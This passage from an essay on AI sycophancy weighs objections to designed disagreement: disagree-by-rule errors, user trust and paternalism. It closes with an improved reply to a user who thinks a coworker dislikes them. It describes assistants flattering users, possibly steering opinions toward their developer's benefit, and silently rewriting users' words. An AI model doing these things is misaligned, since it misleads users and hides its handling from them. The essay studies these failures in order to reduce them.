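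Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to reproduce the polls' results. An assistant might lead people to the same opinions by worse means, and it might sometimes have information that the people deliberating lacked. The polls also go out of date, and all of the ones used here came from the United States. They are more useful as a warning sign. If an assistant consistently moves people's opinions in the opposite direction from deliberation, someone should find out why, particularly if the change would benefit the assistant's developer.

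### Objections to designed disagreement

An assistant that disagrees by rule is no better informed than one that agrees by rule. Suppose users contradict an assistant's answers 100 times and are right 40 times. An assistant that always accepts the correction ends up right 40 times, and one that never does ends up right 60 times. An assistant that accepts 30 of the 40 good corrections and rejects 45 of the 60 wrong ones ends up right 75 times. But a test that includes only the 60 wrong corrections would give the highest score to the assistant that never accepts any. The GPT-4.1 result shows that an instruction against sycophancy can produce the same kind of error.

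This is a strong objection to opening every reply with "wait a minute" or always attaching a counterargument, since someone who believes that smoking causes cancer doesn't need to hear the other side. It is a weaker objection to removing the user's opinion from the question, because the model then has no opinion to agree or disagree with and has to work from the evidence.

Pushback may also reduce users' trust. Iyer notes that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments consistently rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and more trustworthy, and Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version got lower ratings than the rest. An honest assistant can't help users who leave it for a flattering one. But this drawback may be smaller than it looks. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, people rated GPT-5 below the other models on most qualities and rated DeepSeek's model well, yet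 the two had about the same influence on opinion. People can apparently take in what an assistant tells them without enjoying the conversation much. However, those participants had agreed to finish a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether customers would keep using an assistant they liked less.

Paternalism is the hardest charge to answer in general, because somebody has to decide which users need a challenge. By default, OpenAI has the assistant assume that users' long-term goals include learning and seeking the truth. About half of the PRISM participants mentioned truthfulness unprompted, so the assumption is reasonable for many people, but it is still a guess about each of them. OpenAI limits the assistant to mentioning a concern briefly and respectfully, then accepting the user's decision. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant replies that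 scientists disagree but that it isn't there to persuade anyone.

Raising an objection once seems about right for most conversations. The user can still ignore it, whereas withholding it makes the choice for them. Askell similarly told Axios that people like others to look out for them without being paternalistic. By this standard, silent rewriting is more troubling than open disagreement. If one model quietly changes "I'm convinced she hates me" into a neutral question for another to answer, the user doesn't know that the assistant has set their words aside. Showing the rewritten question at the top of the reply would fix this, though it would make the reply less charming.

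An assistant also has more reason to speak up when the user is about to do something hard to undo and it can add something they haven't considered. A user grumbling about Maya on a Friday night doesn't need a list of alternative explanations, but if they are drafting a complaint to her manager, they probably need to hear that she has been covering for two absent colleagues.

### The reply about Maya

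The user wrote, "ugh maya hasn't answered me since monday lol, she def can't stand me". Of the four replies that opened the discussion, the casual one that disagreed comes closest to following these rules, but it can be improved:

"oof, four days is a long wait, no wonder it's bugging you. it's a slightly bad sign, but it's still more likely she's fine with you. has she answered anyone else since monday?"

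The lower case and the "oof" match the user's style. The first sentence acknowledges the feeling without endorsing the conclusion, and the second gives an estimate. With the invented office figures used earlier, the silence raises the chance that Maya dislikes the user from 20% to 33%, so the silence is a bad sign, but the user is still probably wrong. A formal user should get the same estimate in formal words, and a user who had opened with "I'm sure it's nothing" should also get the same estimate. The reply doesn't compliment the user on reading people well, because nothing in the message supports that.

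The assistant ends by asking for the fact that would change its answer most. Suppose the user replies that Maya has answered everyone else. If people treat someone they dislike this way 30% of the time, and anyone else 5% of the time, the chance that she dislikes the user rises from 20% to 60%. The assistant should then move toward the user's view: "ok yeah, that changes things. i'd lean toward you being right, tho 60/40 at most. could you just ask her?"

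If the user would rather complain than investigate, the assistant can drop the subject and sympathise about the week, but it still shouldn't say that Maya can't stand the user. It could record in its memory that, as of Friday, the user said Maya had replied to everyone else since Monday but not to the user, and leave the reason open until somebody has asked her.
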